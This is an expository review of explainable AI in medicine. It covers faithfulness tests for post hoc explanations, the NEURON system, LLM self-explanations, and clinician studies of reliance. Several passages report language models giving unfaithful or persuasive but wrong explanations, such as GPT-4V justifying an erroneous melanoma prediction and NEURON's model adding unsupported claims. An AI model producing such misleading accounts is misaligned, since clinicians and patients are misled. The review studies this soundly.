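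| Do the reasons reflect what produced the output? | Do they support the conclusion? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | XPLAIN lowers a dose because high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis |
| Yes | No | The rule learner's asthma rule, as a reason for home treatment |
| No | Yes | A reasoning program finds a good medical reason for a network's correct label |
| No | No | NEURON's text mentions drugs that the patient is not receiving |

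Whether a reason is good enough depends on the conclusion. A history of asthma supports the prediction that a patient will probably survive under the hospital's usual care, but not a decision to withdraw that care.

The term "post hoc" only describes where an explanation came from. Paul and colleagues' proofs are post hoc, because a separate solver constructs them after the model has produced its output, but they are exactly true of the model. An explanation can also be faithful to one part of a system and leave out the rest. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, demonstrates this with two simulated robots that search a flat for lost keys. A display shows why a robot asks where the owner last saw the keys, but it isn't meant to explain the machine-learned parts, such as how the robots move.

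### Three tests

An unfaithful explanation may read just as well as a faithful one, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

One way to test whether an explanation is post hoc is to give the explainer (the program that produces the explanation) an output that the model didn't produce. An explainer that works from the model's calculation should fail or report a mismatch, while one that produces post hoc justifications will justify whatever output it receives. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a similar failure, in which a program highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that a network was using. Its map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

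Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the input it cites. If it attributes a prediction to high lactate, they can enter a normal lactate value, keep every other input the same and see whether the prediction changes. Or they can remove the part that supposedly did the reasoning, such as a causal graph, and see whether the system still gives the same advice.

Here is the output swap with invented numbers. A network diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and an explainer writes a paragraph supporting each diagnosis. Researchers take 100 patients whom the network diagnosed correctly. For each one, they ask the explainer to explain the correct diagnosis and, separately, a wrong one. Doctors find 98 of the explanations for correct diagnoses convincing, and 95 of those for wrong diagnoses. Bayes' theorem shows how much a convincing explanation is worth:

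odds that the diagnosis is right = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Before reading the explanation, a doctor should put the odds that the diagnosis is correct at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The explainer produces convincing explanations for 98% of correct diagnoses and 95% of wrong ones, so a convincing explanation raises the odds only to 4 × 0.98 / 0.95 = 4.13, a probability of 80.5%, and the doctor learns almost nothing from it. If the explainer had produced convincing explanations for only 20% of the wrong diagnoses, the odds would rise to 19.6, a probability of 95%.

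An explainer could do well here using medical knowledge alone. To test faithfulness, the researchers should also take patients whom the network misdiagnosed and tell the explainer that the network diagnosed them correctly. A faithful explainer would reject that claim too.

Changing the stated reason and checking whether the prediction changes is a more direct test of faithfulness. For an asthmatic in the invented hospital's intensive care unit, the model predicts a 5% risk. Removing asthma from the input lowers the prediction only to 4%, while removing intensive care raises it to 30%, so an explanation that credits asthma for the low risk fails the test. But if either of two findings would be enough on its own to produce the prediction, researchers have to change both.

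Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes designing models for this test. A model should have readable intermediate steps on which its output depends, so that a person can change one and see the effect. Yang considers some neuro-symbolic models a good example, because each step of a symbolic proof can serve this purpose. But the X-ray system that confuses a collapsed lung with fluid would also pass the test, because changing its answer for "collapsed lung" to "no" would change its decision about urgency, even though the image shows fluid.

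Removing a part to test it can mislead in two ways. If researchers retrain the system without it, the other parts may learn to compensate, and the part will look useless when it wasn't. If the advice gets worse, as Delphi's estimated results did without its causal graph, the part was useful, but not necessarily for the reason the explanation gives. More drastic *sanity checks* remove everything a model has learned. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation programs gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

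### What NEURON measured

NEURON is a useful case for these tests because it combines a statistical model, a medical ontology and a language model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the records of 13,659 intensive care stays, about 15% of which ended in death. The predictor receives 18 facts, such as age, urine output and blood pressure, along with information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary arranged in a hierarchy. One program converts each patient's SNOMED terms into 32 numbers that reflect their positions in the hierarchy, and another counts the terms in each broad category.

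| AUC of the prediction method | 18 facts | With the 32 numbers | With the category counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder (another kind of neural network) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The ontology passes this version of the removal test, since removing the ontology lowers the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. Some of that benefit may not be available in practice, though. Hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes at discharge, so if the SNOMED terms come from those codes, they could include complications that developed after the prediction.

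NEURON produces its explanation after the prediction. It calculates SHAP values and gives them to the language model, along with the patient's measurements, the SNOMED terms, a table of medical thresholds and the clinical notes. The language model then writes a section on each kind of evidence and a summary. One summary attributes a low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs, but the predictor has no mechanism for this and never receives the notes. The instructions also forbid any mention of SHAP or "internal mechanics", so a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell which statements describe the prediction and which are medical commentary.

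Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the explanations 30 times, apparently for a single stay, and had a different language model score them from 0 to 1. They compared the explanations with a plain list of the SHAP values in words.

| Score from the language model | SHAP values in words | NEURON |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
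| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

More than 99% of the improvement in the average comes from the three scores that don't measure faithfulness. NEURON's explanations read much better than the SHAP values, but the judge found them hardly any more faithful. The faithfulness score is itself only the judge's opinion of whether the text matches the contributing factors the judge was shown.

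Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the text covers 94% of the total weight of the important SHAP values. But they left the 32 ontology numbers out of this calculation because nobody can say what each number means. If those numbers carried 40% of the weight for some patient, the text would cover 94% of the other 60%, or about 56% of the total. NEURON's explanations therefore partly leave out the ontology numbers, which are what make it neuro-symbolic.

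NEURON's developers tested whether the SHAP values predict how the output changes when the inputs change, and the error was small. They did not run that test on the written reasons or swap the output. Suitable cases would be easy to find. At the cut-off they used, the best model recognised only 18% of the patients who died, so it must have missed about 500 deaths in the validation data. NEURON's table of medical knowledge lists the direction in which each finding should move the risk, so researchers could reverse the SHAP values and count how often the text mentions the contradiction.

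Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the language model added unsupported information despite strict instructions, and they recommend using its text alongside SHAP. They plan a study with clinicians.

### When a language model explains its own answer

In NEURON and Delphi, the language model explains another program's output, and its only information about that program comes from its instructions. Anything it adds about how the program reached its output is a guess. The evidence is mixed on whether a language model can explain a prediction better when it made the prediction itself.

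*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can edit an input so that their own prediction changes, by running them on the edited version. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also agreed more closely with the reasons people gave. This shows that a model can predict its own behaviour, but it may still be unable to identify why it gave the original answer.

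*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior. The explanations improved the other models' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so a predictor that was right 70% of the time might be right 80% of the time with the explanation. The paper finds that weak models produce poor explanations of their own behavior, but that beyond a modest level of ability, larger models don't reliably produce better ones.

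A model's reports about its own state may be less reliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests statements such as "I'm uncertain". Rewording the situation changed these reports, even though the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same. A doctor who asks a language model how sure it is about a diagnosis should therefore be cautious about the reply.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests of faithfulness suit language models at all. A model can give different answers to the same input, and asking for an explanation can affect the answer. Researchers can account for the randomness by repeating the unedited question. Suppose the answer changes 10% of the time when the unedited question is repeated, and 35% of the time after an edit to the stated reason. Only about 25 of those 35 percentage points are evidence that the reason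 mattered.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. One of Rudin's arguments is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Even if an explanation is right 90% of the time, users can't tell which cases are in the other 10%.

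A stand-in model can also match the original model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's predictions, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. To find out, someone would have to change the recorded race and rerun COMPAS itself, which is possible only if race is one of its inputs.

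Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project on power failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the researchers correct the data and improve their predictions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed policy that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

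The eight methods in the Pittsburgh comparison performed almost equally well on the measure closest to the actual decision, which is a strong argument against complicated hybrid systems for ordinary patient records. NEURON starts from 18 familiar facts, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared only methods that are hard to read, so we can't tell from their results whether logistic regression would have done as well.

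The argument is weaker for images, where a readable model still needs something to turn pixels into findings. Rudin thinks designers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but a concept bottleneck leaves the recognition of each concept unexplained. An explanation of a black box can also be correct. In the invented hospital, the proof that being in intensive care guarantees the label "low" is exact, though it doesn't cover patients elsewhere. And a readable model can still base its predictions on bad reasons, as with the asthma rule.

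### Objections from medicine

Researchers in medicine and law have objected to post hoc explanations without insisting on readable models. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists instability and limited fidelity as problems.

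Babic and colleagues add that explanations don't make it much easier to find out who or what caused a mistake. Modern systems have several parts, each of which may be a black box, so an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations. This problem is especially serious in hybrid systems such as Delphi, where an investigator would need to know about the network, the rules and the balance between them.

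They would rather have regulators require clinical trials for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users request outputs for different inputs, so a doctor could change the stated reason and see whether the output changes. But for decisions about fairness, such as when software helps decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model even if it were less accurate.

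*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is similarly sceptical. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and her colleagues think explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not an individual prediction, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

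Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. When a program highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether it recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But a doctor who is told that a prediction depends on blood glucose knows what glucose is and can check it. NEURON's inputs include 18 facts that a doctor can check and 32 ontology numbers that are as hard to interpret as pixels, even though they come from a medical vocabulary.

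The objections also don't apply to a hybrid system's rules when those rules are part of the calculation. If a rule prevents home treatment for an asthmatic, citing it gives the actual reason for the decision. The objections do apply when a doctor mistakes SHAP values for medical causes. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume causality when an explanation reflects only correlations.

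### Accuracy before explanation

Another response is to care less about explanations and more about whether the system works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this view reliabilism and cites the philosopher Alex John London as a proponent. Reliabilists argue that doctors should judge software by the same standards as other medical interventions, many of which they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

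Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. A reliabilist would therefore prefer a well-tested black box to an untested system with a persuasive causal explanation.

The pneumonia study is consistent with this view, because the mistake would have been to use an accurate prediction for a purpose nobody had tested it for. But people noticed the danger by reading a rule. The ordinary test on old records would not have revealed it, and a trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical.

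Reliabilism therefore works best for parts of a hybrid system whose predictions doctors can later check, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid. It is harder to apply to treatment advice. Delphi's estimated results vary so much with the method of calculation that nobody can yet call it reliable, so there is no tested accuracy to prefer over an explanation. A model can also be accurate on average but wrong about a small group. Asthmatics outside intensive care are 1% of the invented hospital's patients, so a model could be wrong about all of them and still be 99% accurate.

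Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between testing a model and explaining it. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before starting a slow and expensive trial. They also point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because using them safely requires some knowledge of how they work and fail.

### Can a doctor judge a reason on its merits?

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations even when they don't reproduce a system's reasoning. People rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. Clancey similarly found that physicians struggled to explain rules they followed successfully. Simplified scientific models are also literally false, but they help people understand and predict things. An explanation that helps a doctor predict how the software will respond to different inputs teaches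 the doctor something useful about it.

They also distinguish justifying the software's output from justifying the doctor's decision. An explanation can give a doctor evidence for a decision, especially when combined with information about how developers built and tested the system. On this view, a reason isn't bad just because a separate program suggested it. If the explanation cites high calcium, a doctor can check the patient's blood test and look up how calcium affects digitalis. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all post hoc explanations. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes a related complaint that research on explainable medical AI has neglected justification.

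Checking each reason separately isn't enough, because the explainer also chooses which reasons to mention. Suppose a patient has three findings that favour a drug and four that count against it. An explainer meant to support the drug can list the three and leave out the four. Every statement would be true and medically relevant, but the doctor could still reach the wrong conclusion. Delphi has this weakness in a mild form, since its language model gets a separate list of the guidelines in favour but not of those against.

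A hospital could reduce the problem by asking the explainer for the best reasons for and against each option before telling it which one the system chose. The doctor could then compare the two sides. But this would only help the doctor judge the advice, and engineers need to know what the system did. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, therefore insist that an explanation must come directly from the knowledge the program used to solve the problem. A doctor using the old digitalis advisor could have accepted a smaller dose for a patient with myxedema for excellent reasons, and the mistake in the program would have remained.

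## Do these explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A doctor can ignore a faithful explanation, misread it, or follow bad advice because the explanation made it sound right. The only way to find out whether explanations help is to test them on people. Researchers have asked clinicians what they think of explanations, checked whether explanations make them follow the software's advice more often, and counted how many of their decisions are correct. None of the studies below measured the most important outcome, whether patients do better.

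Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies of this kind in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They write that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Feature importance was by far the most common type of explanation, appearing in 58 studies. Only five tested a system that joins knowledge-based reasoning to trained models, and only four directly compared different explanation methods. A study of a single method can't show whether another explanation, or none, would have worked better. The review covers papers up to May 2024, before the larger experiments described below came out.

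### What clinicians like

Asking clinicians to rate an explanation is quick and easy. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6, apparently out of 5. The paper warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, 10 clinicians rated explanations from SHAP, a Bayesian network and a program called AraucanaXAI, but only two agreed to think aloud while using them.

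Clinicians seem to like explanations that match what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, ten heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff said that SHAP agreed with their clinical experience. One said they would have guessed the top factor, a blood marker of heart strain. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Such agreement is reassuring, but an explanation can be most useful when it looks wrong. The Pittsburgh rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would have scored badly for agreement with clinical experience, but it was probably the most valuable thing the researchers learned from their rules.

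In one study, *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) built a hybrid system that predicts the risk of complications in pregnancy and asked 14 clinicians in Bangladesh about it. Twelve rules based on obstetric guidelines produce a risk score, which XGBoost uses as one of its eight inputs. As in Delphi, the rules are "fuzzy", meaning a patient can partly meet a condition. The clinicians looked at three cases and chose among three explanations of each.

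| Preferred explanation | Low-risk case | Medium-risk case | High-risk case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, SHAP and clinical measurements | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| SHAP only | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Risk score only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The hybrid explanation won 30 of the 42 choices, or 71.4%. Yesmin and colleagues report a chi-square test with p < 0.001, but this test treats the answers as independent although, as with Delphi's ratings, each clinician gave several. A standard correction is

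effective number of answers = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number of answers from each, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. If ρ were 0.5, the 42 choices would be worth only 21 independent ones.

Even so, the preference is probably real. In the low-risk case, 11 of 14 people chose the hybrid explanation, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if they were picking at random. But the lead shrank to 8 to 6 in the high-risk case, where a good explanation matters most. The hybrid explanation also contained more information than the others, so the clinicians may have preferred it for the extra measurements rather than the rules.

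The clinicians, who all had less than five years of experience, were not especially impressed with any of the explanations. They rated clarity at about 3 out of 5 on average, and in 54.8% of answers they said they would trust the explanation in practice. They also pointed out that the system lacked obstetric history and the length of the pregnancy. This feedback is more useful than these figures.

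A larger problem, which a preference survey could not detect, was that the input SHAP ranked as most important was synthetic. Yesmin and colleagues had generated this input, a score for access to healthcare, from regional statistics and added it to an existing dataset. The explanation may be faithful to the model, but it gives a doctor no reason to believe anything about a particular patient.

*From engineering principles to healthcare practice* by Domingues (2026) describes another hybrid system, which combines a medical ontology, rules meant to enforce guidelines, and a choice of statistical methods. Clinicians rated the clarity of its decisions at 6.2 out of 7. The abstract also reports a 78% reduction in guideline violations, "reducing the contraindication rate from 18% to 6%". (A contraindication is a reason not to give a patient a certain treatment.) That drop is a 67% reduction, not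 78%, but the two figures may refer to different things, since giving a contraindicated treatment is only one way to violate a guideline.

Either figure would be a large improvement in the advice, at least when measured against the guidelines. But the software was working on old records and no clinician had to decide anything, so this doesn't test the explanations. It is also a little surprising that 6% remained. Rules that strictly block contraindicated treatments should leave none, unless they don't cover some contraindications or the records lack the facts that would trigger the rules.

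In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues studied what happens when explanations conflict. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two cases in which AI software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. In one case, two explanation methods gave different reasons, and only one of them included the vital sign that had set off the alarm. The clinicians weren't very worried about this as long as the alert was accurate. They also thought explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once people know it works.

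This attitude is sensible if an alert only means that someone should check on the patient. It is riskier for treatment advice, because two reasons for the same prediction can call for different treatments. Nobody on a real ward knows yet whether the alert is accurate, either.

### Following the advice more often

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and explanations can affect one without the other. The effect of explanations on trust is mixed. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one had unclear results.

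To measure reliance, researchers often record a clinician's decision before and after the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

It is 0 if the clinician ignores the advice and 1 if the clinician adopts it completely.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the software's advice, which showed the result only, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Among residents, the average weight of advice was 0.51 with the result only, 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation.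 Senior faculty members were more sceptical of the result only, at 0.34, but also reached 0.73 with the clinical explanation.

So translating SHAP values into medical language makes advice more persuasive, but doesn't necessarily improve anyone's judgement. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the software advises 4, and the surgeon settles on 3.5. The weight of advice is (2 − 3.5) / (2 − 4) = 0.75. Following the advice was a good decision if the patient needs 4 units, but if the patient needs 2, the surgeon has replaced a correct order with a wrong one. The weight of advice is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include what the patient needed, so a fluent explanation of random numbers could score just as well.

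An explanation that improved judgement would lead clinicians to give more weight to good advice and less to bad advice. The average weight they give to advice across all cases can't show whether an explanation does this or makes all advice more convincing.

The same difficulty applies to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which reports how often participants agreed with advice on diagnosing a throat infection. Average agreement was 0.42 with advice from the Centor score, a simple clinical prediction rule. It was 0.63 with advice from an AI model that listed the contribution of each feature, and 0.76 when the model showed similar examples instead. The type of explanation affects how persuasive a model is. But the Centor score and the AI model differed in both the advice and the way the software presented it, so comparing them can't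 show that people distrust rules.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) offer a better measure in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They compare the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate, and check whether the clinician then moved closer to the model:

- **Appropriate reliance:** the clinician moved closer when the model was more accurate, or did not when it wasn't.
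- **Overreliance:** the clinician moved closer although the model was not more accurate.
- **Underreliance:** the clinician did not move closer although the model was more accurate.

Suppose a clinician estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 140 days old, then sees the model's estimate of 160 and changes the answer to 155. If the true age is 165 days, the model was off by 5 days and the clinician's first estimate by 25, so moving toward the model's estimate was appropriate reliance. If the true age is 145 days, the model was off by 15 days and the clinician's first estimate by only 5, so the same change was overreliance.

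Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician each estimated the ages of fetuses in 65 images. They did this three times, at least a day apart: unaided, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of images from the training data.

| | Unaided | With the estimate | With the explanation too |
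|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate made a large difference, but adding the explanation did not significantly change the error, the weight of advice or the share of appropriate reliance. It made participants slightly more confident. Some of the small improvement in the last column could also come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations in the final round.

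The effect of the explanations varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. With the explanation, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. The participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved, so they had some idea of whether the explanations were working for them. One person who got worse had lost interest in the model's predictions because of the explanations. Another participant complained that the software compared different bones of the skull.

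The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so anyone who always copied its answer would have beaten the average participant who saw an explanation. Sonographers normally work out gestational age by measuring the fetus, and they had no training in judging it by eye. An explanation that merely made people follow the model's predictions would have looked like a success on this task.

### When the AI is wrong

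A study can test for overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) meets this condition. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of each person's 12 photographs.

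Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four versions. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much each version changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Version | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
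|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions rank in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have mostly changed how willing people were to follow the AI, and to have done little to help them tell good predictions from bad ones. Judged by the last column alone, the language model would have looked like the best choice.

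The written explanations applied vague criteria to ambiguous features, and rarely mentioned signs that weren't there. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, for example, the language model pointed out that one half didn't match the other. People also trusted its poor explanations more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, says doctors may as a result have to both find the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of a wrong one.

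### How accurate must the AI be?

If an explanation makes people follow the AI more often, its value depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the language model's explanation added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. So:

value of the explanation = 4.8 × a − 6.5 × (1 − a) = 11.3 × a − 6.5

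When the AI is right 83.3% of the time, as in the experiment, the explanation raises accuracy by 2.9 points, which matches the difference between +7.7 and +4.8 in the table. This gain falls to zero when a is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. If the AI were right only half the time, the explanation would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points.

Using the AI with the language model's explanation improves on unaided accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. The change in accuracy is 13.4 × a − 21.1 × (1 − a), where a is the proportion of cases the AI gets right. If the AI were right 59% of the time, accuracy would be higher with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but highest without the AI.

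These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad. If being misled does k times as much harm as being corrected does good, the explanation's value at 83.3% accuracy is proportional to 4.0 − 1.08 × k, so it does more harm than good when k is above about 3.7. For a disease like melanoma, k could plausibly be 4, because a missed case can be fatal.

The thresholds are rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions and the overall differences between the versions were not statistically significant. The extra loss from the language model when the AI was wrong was significant, though (p = 0.035). The formula also assumes that people would react to each prediction in the same way if the AI were less accurate, but they might notice its mistakes and stop relying on it.

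The AI's average accuracy across a hospital may also be the wrong number to use. Even if the AI averaged 99%, its accuracy could be zero for the invented hospital's asthmatics outside intensive care, and a persuasive explanation could then only harm those patients.

### Were the doctors really harder to mislead?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's prediction raised that by about 21 percentage points. This time the prediction on its own helped most and the language model's explanation helped least, though the difference of 8.1 percentage points was not statistically significant.

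When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any version. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. Xu's reason, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but another possible reason is that the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, accuracy stays the same, even though the physician has been misled. The lay people started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. A fairer comparison would count how often people in each group adopted the AI's wrong answer.

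Medical students did the same hard task as the physicians and relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise protects people from relying too much on AI. But the physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the photographs, yet with its help the physicians gave the right first answer for only about a third.

The written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, which was that their confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a dermatologist, and a score that counts only correct answers doesn't measure this benefit.

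### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

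Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's mistakes. The rates at which radiologists followed the advice only partly support this conclusion. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

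| Format | AI's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because a list seems complete. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning helped because radiologists followed correct advice more often. They still followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, with or without the reasoning. They also followed correct diagnoses even when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%, against 90.8% when it was sound), which suggests that they weren't checking the steps very closely.

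GPT-4's advice was also slightly more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step. It was right in about 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis, and that could account for a good part of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group was still ahead (p = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a total of eight cases, which would be too few to show whether the format itself helped.

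### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference between the studies is the language model's role. In the skin study, a separate neural network made every prediction and GPT-4V then had to explain it, the same post hoc arrangement as in NEURON and Delphi. GPT-4V justified the network's wrong predictions as readily as its correct ones. In the radiology study, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving its own diagnosis. That reasoning could change the diagnosis as well as explain it, so the radiologists benefited partly from better advice.

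The participants also differed in their training and in what they knew about the patient. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and worked in their own field with a description of the patient. The lay people had no training and only a photograph. The physicians in the skin study were somewhere in between, with medical training but doing dermatologists' work without a medical history.

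The two studies may not disagree much about doctors. In the skin study, the 95% confidence interval for the written explanation's effect on physicians, compared with the bare prediction, runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points. In the radiology study, the interval for step-by-step reasoning compared with the bare diagnosis runs from +0.3 to +14.2. A benefit of about 2 points would fit both. The clearest finding is that lay people became easier to mislead.

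None of these studies tested the kind of explanation a causal model or a written rule can provide. When a language model describes an irregular border, a reader can check little except the picture. A statement that the low risk depends on intensive care, or that a rule about asthma blocked home treatment, is more specific, so a doctor may more easily spot when it doesn't fit the patient. That is still a hope, and Kyrimi and colleagues' explanations from a Bayesian network didn't change what clinicians planned to do.

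### From correct decisions to patients

A more accurate diagnosis doesn't always help the patient. It may come too late, or the treatment may be the same for either diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues state that they did not assess harm from wrong decisions or any other patient outcome. The skin and ultrasound studies used stored images, so the answers did not affect anyone's care. Delphi comes closest to a clinical test of a system that combines causal models, statistical models and symbolic rules, but its eight physicians only rated treatments for past patients.

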